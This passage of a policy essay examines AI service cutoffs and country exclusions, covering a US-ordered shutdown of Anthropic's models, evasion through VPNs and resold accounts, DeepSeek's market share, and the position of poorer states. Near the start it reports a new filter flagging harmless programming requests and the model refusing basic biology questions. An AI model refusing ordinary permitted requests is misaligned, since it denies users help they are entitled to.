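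Some of the disruption continued after access returned. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users also complained about Fable 5 refusing basic biology questions.

So a host state can usually make a service inconvenient and bargain over the terms of its return, while a supplier can end all access within hours. That speed helps if a model turns out to be dangerous, but it leaves no time to separate the people an order targets from everyone else.

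### How providers exclude whole countries

American AI companies also routinely exclude countries. They publish lists of the countries they serve, which generally leave out countries such as Russia, Iran and Cuba. To enforce these lists, a provider can check which country a customer's IP address is in, ask for a local phone number, accept only certain payment cards or require an identity document.

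Several checks together can stop most excluded users if each user has to pass them individually. If the first check stops 60 percent, the second stops half of those who remain, and the third stops 80 percent of the rest, only 4 percent get through. But a dealer can pass the checks once and sell access to thousands of others. A business that builds an app on a provider's model can also give excluded users access without meaning to, because the provider may see only the business's account and not the people who use the app.

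Stricter checks also exclude people in supported countries. A student in Kampala, for example, may have a phone but no credit card or passport. Free services usually need no card, which makes them more useful to such students and easier to reach from unsupported countries.

It is uncertain how much people in excluded countries still use these services. VPNs hide users' locations, and a provider that discovered extensive use there would have little reason to announce it. The alternatives people use in these countries give an indirect clue.

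### Switching to Chinese models

DeepSeek offers a free chatbot and publishes its model weights. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated DeepSeek's market share at 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia, but low in North America and Europe. The estimates were about 25 percent for Iran and 23 percent for Syria, according to Republic World (2026).

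On these figures, about three-quarters of AI use in Iran goes to something other than DeepSeek. Part of that is probably American services that Iranians reach despite the exclusion. The rest will be other Chinese models, local chatbots and open models that people run themselves. The figures therefore give only an upper limit on the share of use that goes to American services, about three-quarters in Iran and 57 percent in Russia.

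These numbers warrant caution because Microsoft sells AI services that compete with DeepSeek and bases its estimates of AI use on data from its own products. It adjusts the data for differences in devices and internet access between countries, but the adjustment is probably least reliable where few people use Microsoft products or many use VPNs.

Exclusion may still keep some people from using AI at all. Overall AI use was low in Belarus and Cuba, according to *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (ClickOrlando, 2026). Poverty and poor internet connections could also explain this, especially in Cuba.

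Any such effect has not stopped AI use from growing. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), the share of people using AI rose by 31 percent in Iran, 28 percent in Belarus and 25 percent in Russia between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. The Iranian figure is surprising because shutdowns kept most Iranians offline for more than half of that quarter. But it may be right, since anyone who used a chatbot once in the remaining weeks would count as a user.

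In Africa, cost seems to matter more than exclusion. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek use there is two to four times as high as in other regions, and attributes this partly to price, because the full versions of Western models require a credit card or a paid plan. Distribution also matters, since in many countries DeepSeek is popular where it is the default chatbot on phones from Chinese makers such as Huawei.

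Even so, DeepSeek's share was only 11 to 14 percent in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger. If American companies withdrew from those countries, most users would probably lose the service they rely on, but many already have a free replacement on their phones. They would switch much faster than the refineries that made leaded petrol did.

A cutoff by one home state therefore works best when only its own companies offer the ability being restricted. Such a lead may not last long. Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back* reports that Fable 5 returned just as a Chinese model matched a top American one on important cybersecurity tests. People who switch may also get a service with weaker safeguards, or one whose provider ignores requests from the government that ordered the cutoff.

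### The checklist applied to AI services

The checklist gives different answers for the Grok blocks, the June cutoff and the routine exclusion of countries.

| Question | Grok blocks | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off for everyone | Excluding a country from American services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nearly all use pass through firms that officials can list? | No, Grok also ran inside X | Yes, Anthropic and a few resellers | At first, but accounts can change hands |
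| Can officials check cheaply whether the firms obey? | Yes, with a phone | Yes, by trying to use the model | Only partly |
| Would the firms lose more by disobeying than they earn? | Yes, for network operators | Yes | Yes for providers, no for illegal dealers |
| Is a lawful substitute easier than evasion? | No, opening X was just as easy | Yes, other models | Often, DeepSeek |
| Is the money in evasion small? | Probably | Yes, there was no access to sell | No |

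The checklist predicts that use of Grok would not have fallen by half and stayed down. That is plausible because X is easy to open, but without usage figures it is a guess. The test also requires two years, and the blocks were far shorter than that.

The June cutoff passes every question on the checklist, and use of both models fell to zero. This is weak support for the checklist, because nobody can use a model that its owner has switched off. If Anthropic had tried to exclude only foreigners, several answers would have changed, because officials could not have checked each user's nationality and Americans could have sold access to people abroad.

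Excluding a country fails two of the checklist's conditions, because people can profit from evasion and accounts can change hands. It should therefore have a limited effect on the use of American services. Microsoft's figures are consistent with this but too indirect to confirm it.

The checklist also misses most of what the Grok blocks achieved, because it is based on the number of users and leaves out concessions. A block meant to win concessions is better judged by whether one company can grant what the government wants, whether complying would cost the company less than losing the market, and whether officials can verify the result. The Philippines met all three conditions, but a government trying to stop people from running a downloaded model could not.

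### Poorer countries and foreign suppliers

The obvious objection to relying on suppliers is that poorer states have no say in what those suppliers do. A government can use a block to keep a service out or to bargain over it, but not to stop a supplier from withdrawing it. When the June order arrived, users in London, Singapore and the Gulf lost access at the same moment as users in New York. American organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back.

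Rich allies had no more control over access than other countries. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but British users lost access to the model along with everyone else. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, wrote on X that he had "no words" for a policy that would deny Britain the best American models while allowing exports of advanced chips to China. A government with less influence in Washington could expect even less warning.

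The bargaining power that the Grok blocks revealed also varies with the size of the market. X has good reason to want users in Indonesia, which has about 280 million people. If Malawi ordered the same block, the company might have little reason to respond. Trajano proposes common standards for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which would let its smaller members share Indonesia's influence. African fuel importers gained similar bargaining power by acting together.

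*Fable’s Return and Fallout* argues that American restrictions give other countries a strong incentive to build their own leading models or find less restrictive partners. Most poor states cannot build a leading model, and relying on a Chinese service would leave them dependent on a company that answers to Beijing. An open model on local servers is the best protection against a sudden cutoff, if the country can afford the hardware and accepts a somewhat weaker model.

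The case for letting home states act anyway is that poor countries are among the most exposed to a dangerous model, so they gain from a cutoff whoever orders it. But other governments could not judge whether the June order protected them, because Washington had not made its evidence public. If Washington published its reasons and gave some notice, they could prepare, though Washington would still make the decision.
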